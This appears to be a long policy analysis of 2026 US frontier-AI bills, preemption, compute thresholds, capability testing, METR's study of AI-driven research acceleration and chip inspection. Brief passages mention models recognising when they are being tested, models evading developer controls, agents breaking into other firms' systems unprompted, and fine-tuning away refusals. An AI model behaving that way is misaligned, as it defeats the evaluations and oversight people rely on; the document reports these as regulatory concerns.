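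Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced an early version, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would have the Department of Energy test models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer that refused to take part, or withheld information the department asked for, could not deploy its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But a developer that cooperated fully could release its model even if it did badly in the tests.

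### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office, it would have applied the leading state rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers nationwide. Companies that broke them would have faced fines and injunctions. Such an injunction depends on proof that the company broke a rule, but a company can build a dangerous model while following every rule about publishing its plans. The draft also included a federal programme for testing models, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that it was voluntary.

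Seven weeks later, which is fast for Congress, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out, the same two members and four colleagues introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) calls it a "risk-based framework". Most of it fits that description, although the duties depend on a developer's size rather than on an assessment of its models:

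- Any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents.
- A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, must also publish and follow a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit.
- A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, must also hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to assess whether its safety measures are good enough.

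Under the bill, safety measures are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, with each weighted by likelihood and size. The verifier would therefore need to estimate the probability of disaster, which nobody can do reliably. The test would also allow a more useful model to be more dangerous.

The binding limit in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a separate emergency power that would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill's harm threshold is the same as in California's SB 53, at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

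The word "imminent" may add less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Under a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be months away. A developer would argue that officials must expect the disaster soon, and a court would have to choose between the two readings.

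The secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally get a chance to respond and fix the problem first, but in an emergency the order could come before that. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. If both took all the time allowed, the decision would come on day 40. The provisional order would lapse on day 45, so the secretary would have five days to issue a final order, which could last 90 days:

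45 + 90 = 135 days

The restriction would then end unless the secretary made a new finding based on the facts at that time.

At the hearing, the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. Judges could overturn a final order only if it was unreasonable or unlawful, and until a final order was issued, they could review a provisional one only on constitutional claims. The government would therefore bear a light burden of proof. If the government did nothing, the developer would benefit, because a new model would need no approval and an existing order would expire unless renewed.

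An order would also cover modified versions of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. The second provision would address distillation, which New York's legislators left out of their law. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could mean up to ten years in prison.

An order to stop is useful only if the developer can carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill from July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI*, 2026).

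Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the new version with two other proposals from early December and find it the least prescriptive of the three. The revised bill still lets the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not a formal sponsor of the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

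### Approval first, or evaluators on the inside

The other two proposals are stricter. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model, according to his announcement, which Targeted News Service carried on 3 December. As in Trahan's bill, independent organisations would do the testing, under a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

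A model that needs a licence has to wait until the regulator decides, so an underfunded agency could delay every new model without finding anything wrong. Legislators can avoid this by setting a deadline after which approval is automatic, as US drug law did between 1938 and 1962. But a regulator with too few staff may then let dangerous models through.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government testers inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the secretary of commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. For example, a developer could have to pay for the damage if its agent broke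 into another firm's systems without being told to.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, mainly because it is the first bill to directly address the pace of development. Under the bill, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could make companies specify and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to development. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The draft doesn't set these limits, so CAISI would determine how strict they are.

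The secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the draft would not apply for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem. A regulator needs time to hire testers and write standards, so a shorter delay would help only if Congress also provided the money and staff to do this work faster.

### Amodei's plan and Anthropic's draft

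Companies have made proposals too. In his November essay, Amodei suggests five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier of AI. Under his plan, companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

This wait would have the greatest effect when AI research was moving fastest. Suppose each new model makes the next one quicker to build, so the first takes 120 days and a later one takes 15. A 90-day wait would lengthen the first step to 210 days, less than double, and the later step to 105 days, seven times as long. A developer could reduce the delay by using its older model to work on the successor during the wait, but the newest model could not speed up its own replacement right away.

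The wait is a rule in Kaplow's sense, because Congress would set the number in advance. The SAFE AI draft would let CAISI choose a limit later, when it knew more, but CAISI could choose a very loose limit or none at all.

Six weeks before the essay, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic was quietly showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill, which would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

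These figures are almost the same as the FRONTIER Act's, but the procedure is very different. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to ask a federal court for an order instead of issuing one itself. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how the order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, objected that nothing in the draft required the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

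Anthropic confirmed that the draft was its own and called the policies "sensible". A company has some reason to want a judge involved, because officials could misuse a power to shut down its main product. Hashim thinks the draft came from a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted. But a judge with no technical staff would have to weigh disputed test results quickly, and the model could stay in use until the ruling. The FRONTIER Act protects companies from abuse differently. Its order takes effect first, then expires unless officials justify it.

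| Proposal | What brings a model under review | Who can stop it | Who has to make the case | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP | The Energy Department, if the developer won't cooperate | The developer only has to take part | A cooperating developer can release |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Audits and incident reports | A court, if the developer breaks its duties | The government | Release goes ahead |
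| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP, with outside assessment of the largest developers | The secretary of commerce | The government | Release goes ahead, and orders lapse |
| MONITOR Act | A planned release | The regulator | The developer | The model waits |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Planned release or internal use | The secretary of commerce | The developer on standards, the government on a block | Release probably goes ahead if the model meets the standards |
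| Anthropic's draft | Periodic outside evaluation | A federal court | The government | Release goes ahead |

The procedure matters a lot. Suppose one test suggests a one-in-ten chance that a new model would help a small group make a virus that kills thousands, while a second test finds no such ability. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer would have to resolve the doubt before it could sell the model. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the secretary could probably issue a provisional order, since one in ten is clearly a material risk, and would have at most 45 days to find better evidence. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would have to persuade a judge, who would have both test results and would not have to accept the officials' interpretation of them.

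After criticism of Anthropic's October draft, the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, suggested that future proposals would address some of the problems. Amodei's essay asks for more than the draft did, including the power to block training when safety hasn't kept up with a model's abilities.

### What the White House already asks

The Trump administration has acted without waiting for Congress. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to releases. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also supports industry-wide steps similar to the embedded evaluators that Anthropic had already accepted voluntarily. The SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

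No federal statute on frontier models requires developers to follow the Accord or penalizes them for ignoring it. A company may still find it hard to refuse, because the federal government is a large customer and can create other difficulties for it. Such informal pressure can work faster than a statute, but it gives developers no clear standard to meet, no hearing and no end date for a restriction. A president who lost interest could also drop it suddenly.

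The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have replaced part of this arrangement. Its emergency orders would have been the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would have protected companies from arbitrary demands, but if the secretary of commerce had been unwilling to issue an order, the federal government would have had no other way to act on those grounds.

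### Capture and entrenchment

Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". A speed limit could help the leading company. If every developer had to wait before using a much stronger model in its research, a rival with a sudden breakthrough would find it harder to overtake. The effect depends on how the law defines "much stronger". If a model counts only when it beats the best model anywhere, the leaders would have to wait and the others could catch up. If the law compares it with the developer's own previous model, every developer would have to wait and the companies would stay in roughly the same order.

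Anthropic's October draft suggests a different kind of capture, in which a company seeks weaker rules than legislators plan. The draft appeared three months after the FRONTIER Act and was weaker than the act in several ways, though Hashim thought it better on company security, containment failures and automated research. Strict rules can protect a large company from small rivals, but the draft's critics worried that lax rules would protect it from the government.

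A company's support for a rule doesn't make the rule bad. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote that he was glad the biggest AI companies wanted regulation, and that only a law could require independent monitors for all of them. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy have likewise included embedded evaluators and a blocking power in their draft. These measures would restrict Anthropic as well as its competitors.

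A related worry is that rules written for the largest companies will entrench them, because smaller ones can't afford to comply. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the July FRONTIER Act, replied that it covered only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. The spending tiers support his reply, since a start-up that trained no frontier model would pay nothing. If verification cost a very large developer $20 million a year, it would pay $60 million over three years, or 0.6% of the $10 billion it must have spent to fall into that tier.

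The tiers have a gap, however, because a company counts as large only if it meets both the revenue and spending thresholds. A laboratory that spent $3 billion on a powerful model but sold almost nothing wouldn't have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor. The emergency power would still apply to it, but officials would know less about what it was doing. The July bill also let the regulator raise the thresholds but not lower them, so the regulator could not extend the rules to smaller developers as powerful models became cheaper.

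### Who sets the standard

Other critics say many of these bills leave too much to the companies. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) argues that no real standard exists if each company decides for itself what counts as safe. It wants the regulator to set minimum standards that can never be lowered, and the government to test each developer's models. It also wants an emergency power to cover threats not anticipated in the standards. Of the three December proposals, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to this.

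Private evaluators raise a similar problem if the developer chooses them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies selected. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves and let developers pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. A strict report could still lose an evaluator its next contract. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI expects that such auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits".

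The July FRONTIER Act would deal with part of this by requiring verifiers to get a licence and prove their independence from the industry. They could lose the licence if models they had approved turned out not to be safe enough. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes this system, told Capitol Releases that it would create a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". But the bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they had committed wilful misconduct. Their main reason to be careful would be the threat of losing their licence, which would work only if a regulator noticed mistakes before they led to a disaster.

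Government testers have no contract to lose, but there may not be enough of them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on another proposal for checks before release, concluded that such a requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". It added that with roughly five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors. That seems right for now, since a small expert team could get to know each company well. If dozens of companies reached the frontier, private evaluators would become more useful.

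### The dispute over preemption

Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, has caused as much argument as any of the safety rules. The Great American AI Act draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. It drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption was so sweeping that the bill would do more harm than good as written.

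The July FRONTIER Act narrowed the subject but removed the time limit. States could no longer impose new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind the Act targeted. States could still protect children and regulate how people and businesses use AI.

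Representative Scott Peters, another sponsor, defended this as the alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork". The three existing state laws are so similar that developers don't yet face much of a patchwork, but that could change if other states pass stricter ones. A uniform federal law would prevent conflicting duties, but only the federal government could then strengthen the rules it covered. That is a poor trade if the federal rules are weak, but a more reasonable one if a federal regulator can tighten them without new legislation from Congress.

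Anthropic's position on preemption has been hard to follow. In 2025 Amodei criticised a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules as "too blunt", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Yet the company's leaked draft would override state laws on frontier AI and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. It would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so no federal agency would gain powers equivalent to those the states lost. Cimino later said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

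By December, none of the three main bills overrode stronger state laws. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Dropping preemption may lose votes among members who want a single national rule. But Maloy, a Utah Republican and the only member of her party behind any of the three bills, supports the SAFE AI Act partly because it lets her state set its own safeguards.

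## Can a law measure the capabilities it wants to limit?

Whether a law bans powerful AI, licenses it or gives its developers extra duties, somebody has to be able to tell which systems it covers. Existing laws and bills use three kinds of trigger: the compute used to train a model, the abilities it shows in tests, and the harm it could cause. Compute is the easiest to measure but the weakest indicator of danger. Legislators care about the harm, but nobody can safely test for it.

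### Estimating training compute

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the learned numbers that determine what it writes. To process one token, the computer uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. During training it then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. That makes six operations for every parameter and every token:

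training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations is three times the EU's threshold but less than a third of the 10²⁶ in the American state laws. The developer can calculate the total before training starts from the model's size and the amount of training data. A regulator can check it roughly from the number of chips and how long they ran, so the two don't have to agree on whether the model is dangerous.

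Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. A model with 2 trillion parameters that uses a quarter of them for each token needs the same training compute as the one above.

There is no complete public count of the models above the legal thresholds, since some developers no longer disclose their training compute.

### Why a fixed threshold drifts

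Legislators set a compute threshold based on what models trained with that much compute can do at the time. Better training methods then let developers get the same abilities with less compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. An ability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three. By then, a model with that ability could be trained with less compute than both the EU's threshold and the states'.

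To keep catching that ability, a regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold. But chips also get cheaper, so more developers can afford to cross any given threshold, including some that are years behind the leaders. To keep the law focused on the leaders, the regulator would have to raise the threshold. The right direction depends on whether legislators are worried about a particular ability, such as helping with a biological weapon, or about whatever the most advanced models turn out to do.

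Training compute also leaves out the compute used to run a model. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the 500-billion-parameter model uses about 10¹² FLOP per token, or 10¹⁵ FLOP for a 1,000-token answer. If the model first reasons for 10 million tokens, the answer takes about 10,000 times as much compute and may be far better, but the training compute is the same. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks AI companies run their own models with something like 10,000 times more compute than outside users do.

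Distillation is another gap. Training a model with 20 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 6% of the EU's threshold. If a much larger model generated many of those tokens, the small model may have learned some of the larger one's abilities, but the 6 × 10²³ FLOP doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model.

Later fine-tuning, which is extra training on a narrower set of examples, is even harder to catch. The EU and California both count the compute a developer uses for its own fine-tuning. But once a model's files are public, anyone can teach it a new skill or remove its refusals with a tiny fraction of the original compute.

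### Testing for dangerous abilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation checks whether a model can do a specific task that would help cause a disaster. The quickest evaluations consist of questions, for example about virology. Slower ones test whether an AI agent can break into a simulated company network, or compare how well novices do a laboratory task with and without the model's help. These tests measure danger much more directly than compute does, and they could identify a dangerous small distilled model as easily as a large one.

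A success is better evidence than a failure, though. If an agent breaks into the network, it clearly has the ability. If it doesn't, the testers may have given it the wrong tools or too little time. The results therefore depend heavily on elicitation, the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's abilities. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of breaking in on each independent attempt. Its chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is:

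1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is over 99%. A law that forbids models that "can" break into networks would have to specify how many attempts a test must include, or a developer could pass by making only one.

Small details of a test can also affect its result. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which minor changes to the format of a harmful request made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5–20% of the time. Some models can also recognise tests, and METR's *Notes* from November 2026 describe recent models as increasingly able to tell tests of their behaviour from tests of their abilities.

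METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, produces one of the best-known measures of capability, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Understanding AI reports that METR's estimates for software tasks rose from four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure was double that of the previous leader, released two months earlier. If a legislature had capped time horizons at eight hours in autumn 2025, developers would have exceeded the cap within months, probably before the law took effect.

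Tests also become too easy. In August 2026, according to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic reported that its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to "saturate", meaning they no longer registered improvements. The company said this made it less confident in its assessment of how much AI was speeding up its research. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models for METR and concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

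A legislature that names a test in a statute therefore risks naming one that will soon be useless. A commenter on *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* described a proposed ban on training any model with more than a trillion parameters, more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. GPT-4 scored slightly more than 86% in 2023, so the MMLU limit would rule out successors to models that people have used for years without catastrophe. The commenter admitted that the limits could be much too strict, or too loose if better algorithms made superintelligence possible on a desktop computer, but preferred limits that were too strict.

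### From outcomes to precursors

The British and American bills to ban superintelligence partly avoid these problems by defining it by what a system could do to people, such as defeating the state or disempowering humanity. This definition is close to what the bills' sponsors fear, and it won't go out of date.

*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, written by a lawyer, argues that a court could apply such a definition only after the disaster. This is certainly true of a ban on AI that causes extinction, but less obviously true of a ban on AI that is *able* to cause it, since a court can consider an ability before anyone uses it. The ability would be hard to prove, however, because nobody can safely test whether an AI could cause extinction.

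Courts regularly deal with vague definitions, but the essay argues that they can do so only because society can absorb their mistakes. If a court wrongly decides that a killing was manslaughter and not murder, the result is terrible for those involved, but society carries on. The lawyer also expects companies to treat a ban the way multinationals treat tax law, by staying just inside the wording while defeating most of its purpose, and a ban that they can "80% avoid" would be useless here.

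A reader with experience of the Japanese tax authority replied that vague lines can work better than clear ones, because companies stay further from a line when they don't know exactly where it is. The authority publishes its answers to companies' questions but doesn't let companies use a loophole in bad faith. This approach depends on officials whom companies trust and fear, which a new AI regulator would take years to acquire. Vague lines also suit fines better than prison sentences.

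The essay's solution is to ban measurable precursors. Many laws already punish dangerous steps before any harm occurs. European data protection law lets regulators fine a company for poor security even if nobody has stolen any data, and American export law forbids supplying restricted software without a licence, whatever the supplier intended.

Precursors solve the problem only if they can be measured. The American bill's first precursor characteristic is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. There is now an unusually detailed attempt to measure something close to this.

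### How much faster is AI research at Anthropic?

In the autumn of 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the study. The team, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR accepted no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

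It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would also have been plausible. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

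When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, so a regulator who watched only compute could have missed the change. Watching public models would not have been enough either. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once without a lasting change in pace, but that the internal models make this argument hard to maintain.

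Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion.

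### Could a court apply "greatly accelerate"?

A doubling sounds like a great acceleration, but the bill doesn't specify what has to accelerate, and different measures give very different answers.

| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Progress on the index, all developers' models | 1.4 times the earlier rate |
| Progress at Anthropic due to AI alone, as Lifland and colleagues infer it | 1.7 times |
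| Progress on the index, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
| Code per engineer at Anthropic | 8 times an earlier level |
| Speed of researchers' work, as Cotra infers it | About 10 times |
| The same, in informal reports from Anthropic staff | About 12 times |

The second figure comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which combines METR's doubling with METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 could decide a case. "AI makes progress twice as fast" and "progress is twice as fast, mainly because of AI" sound almost identical, but METR's central estimates fall short of the first and roughly meet the second.

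The figure for code is from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which says the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wasn't involved in the study, explains why doubling the pace of AI progress could require researchers' work to speed up tenfold. AI progress comes from more compute and better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and experiments. If these matter equally and experiments don't speed up, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Because new ideas also get harder to find, Cotra estimates about ten times, with a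 lot of uncertainty.

That would be like giving each researcher ten days of work time for every calendar day. It is a much stronger claim than saying they write ten times as much code. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* draws a similar distinction and finds it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were giving staff even a fourfold gain of this kind at the time.

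Suppose Congress defined "greatly" as at least twice as fast on the index. METR's best estimate is 1.9 times, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A civil court, which asks what is more likely than not, would find the evidence almost evenly balanced. A criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, which an interval with values on both sides of the limit can't provide. If the limit were 1.25 times, the whole interval would be above it, but the defence could still cite the analysis that gave 1.1.

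The bill also concerns the capacity of a particular system, while METR measured the pace of a whole company that uses several models. An experiment in which some engineers work without a model could isolate its effect, but METR (2026) has had trouble with such experiments because developers avoid submitting tasks that they might have to do without AI. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Surveys are easier to run but provide weaker evidence. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

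The word "automate" is unqualified, as Del Schlangen pointed out in Reason, which gives prosecutors another way to bring a case. But it isn't clear how much of the research a system must do to count as automating it. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw signs that this might come soon. A defendant would cite the current limits, and a prosecutor would cite the signs of change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) treats the meaning of AI-driven self-improvement as an open question for regulators.

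A numerical threshold doesn't end such disputes. Anthropic's own threshold, as Cotra describes it, is met when the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the speedup is plausibly due to AI automating research. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said they might already have crossed its early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling potential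 investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra thinks it has already met.

A court could still apply the phrase. Judges regularly interpret words such as "substantial", and they can order a company to hand over confidential evidence. The more serious problem is that developers couldn't predict how a court would rule, which is unfair when the penalty may be prison. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by naming an index, a baseline period and an independent body to do the measuring, although developers could then tune their models to score badly on that index. The British draft avoids the measurement, because a company's records can show whether a person approved each stage of the research.

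### Certifying a failure rate

Levy and Perl examined the EU AI Act, the NIST framework, China's rules and the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, and found that no major framework sets a measurable standard for acceptable risk or provides a way to check that a system meets one. The American state laws come a little closer, since they define a catastrophe by the number of victims or the cost of the damage, but they don't set a limit on how probable one may be.

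Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. The Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, but neither legislators nor the Commission have said how to calculate it. The provider of a system on the high-risk list can also avoid the high-risk category by concluding that its system poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues warn that letting companies choose the method invites "risk hacking", in which a company picks whichever calculation puts its product in a lower tier.

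Levy and Perl propose a certificate with two stages. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable probability of failure, δ, and the range of conditions in which the system must work. This is a political decision, like choosing a speed limit. Then a statistical test determines whether the system meets these requirements. The test takes an input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies. It records the system's confidence in the highest-scoring wrong answer for each copy, and uses the spread of these scores to estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer. It repeats this for many photographs and calculates an upper limit on the failure rate. Testers don't need access to the system's inner workings.

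The main example is a car's automatic emergency brake, for which Levy and Perl borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. They use a standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, to calculate in advance how many samples this takes. For 99% confidence, even if the system appears never to fail, the formula requires:

number of samples ≥ 4.6 ÷ (2 × δ²)

The test needs about 23,000 samples to check a limit of one failure in 100, which is easy, and 2.3 million for one in 1,000. For one in a billion it needs 2.3 × 10¹⁸, which would take about 73,000 years at a million samples a second. Counting failures instead would take far fewer trials, but still about 4.6 billion without a failure. On very small networks, the test's estimates were within one percentage point of exact calculations. That is good for many purposes, but one percentage point is ten million times larger than one in a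 billion.

The method has other limits that matter more for frontier models. It covers random variation within the certified conditions, such as glare or a scratched lens, but excludes deliberate attacks and unfamiliar situations, which are at the center of the worst fears about frontier models. A terrorist might try thousands of requests until one works, or an agent might face a situation that nobody planned for. The formal guarantee also requires the scores to follow a bell curve, which they often don't for language models when the inputs contain random typing errors, although the estimates were still very accurate in one such comparison.

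The certificate therefore looks more useful for the EU's high-risk products than for powerful general-purpose models. The first stage would help with both, because it would make a public authority state how much risk it accepts before a company has a finished product to defend.

### Errors in both directions

| Trigger | Harmless systems it catches | Dangerous systems it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large models with no dangerous abilities | Distilled models, efficient new designs, and models that gain ability from computation during use |
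| Tested capability | Models that do well on a test but couldn't cause the harm in practice | Models that testers didn't push hard enough, and abilities that nobody tested for |
| Ability to cause a disaster | Systems that a court wrongly believes could do it | Systems whose danger nobody can prove in time |
| Precursor abilities | Ordinary coding and security tools | Systems that become dangerous in a way that isn't on the list |

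Legislators can use compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which to restrict. Suppose developers release 200 models, of which ten are dangerous. A compute threshold selects 40 models, including eight of the dangerous ones. Testers detect six of those eight but also wrongly flag eight of the 32 harmless models. The law therefore restricts 14 models and misses four dangerous ones, including two that nobody tested.

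If the regulator abolished the threshold and tested all 200, it would catch seven or eight of the ten dangerous models, but would also wrongly flag about 48 harmless ones. Better tests would reduce both kinds of error, while moving the threshold only reduces one kind by increasing the other. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after a model is flagged. Two unnecessary weeks of testing do far less harm than a wrongful criminal conviction, so a trigger that is accurate enough to start an inspection may be far too crude to define a crime.

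## Could limits be enforced, at home and across borders?

A company that wants to break a limit on AI training won't report what it is doing, so officials need evidence that the company can't easily hide. A government can get much of this evidence from companies in its own country by passing a law. To check on companies abroad, it needs the consent of other governments, some of which may want to cheat.

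### What inspectors could find

Chips are the easiest thing to count, because a few companies dominate their production. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. A government could record every chip at the first sale, make owners report resales, and send inspectors to data centres to compare serial numbers with the register. They would not have to check every chip. If a company has secretly moved 1% of its chips elsewhere, a random sample of 300 from the register will include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time:

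1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

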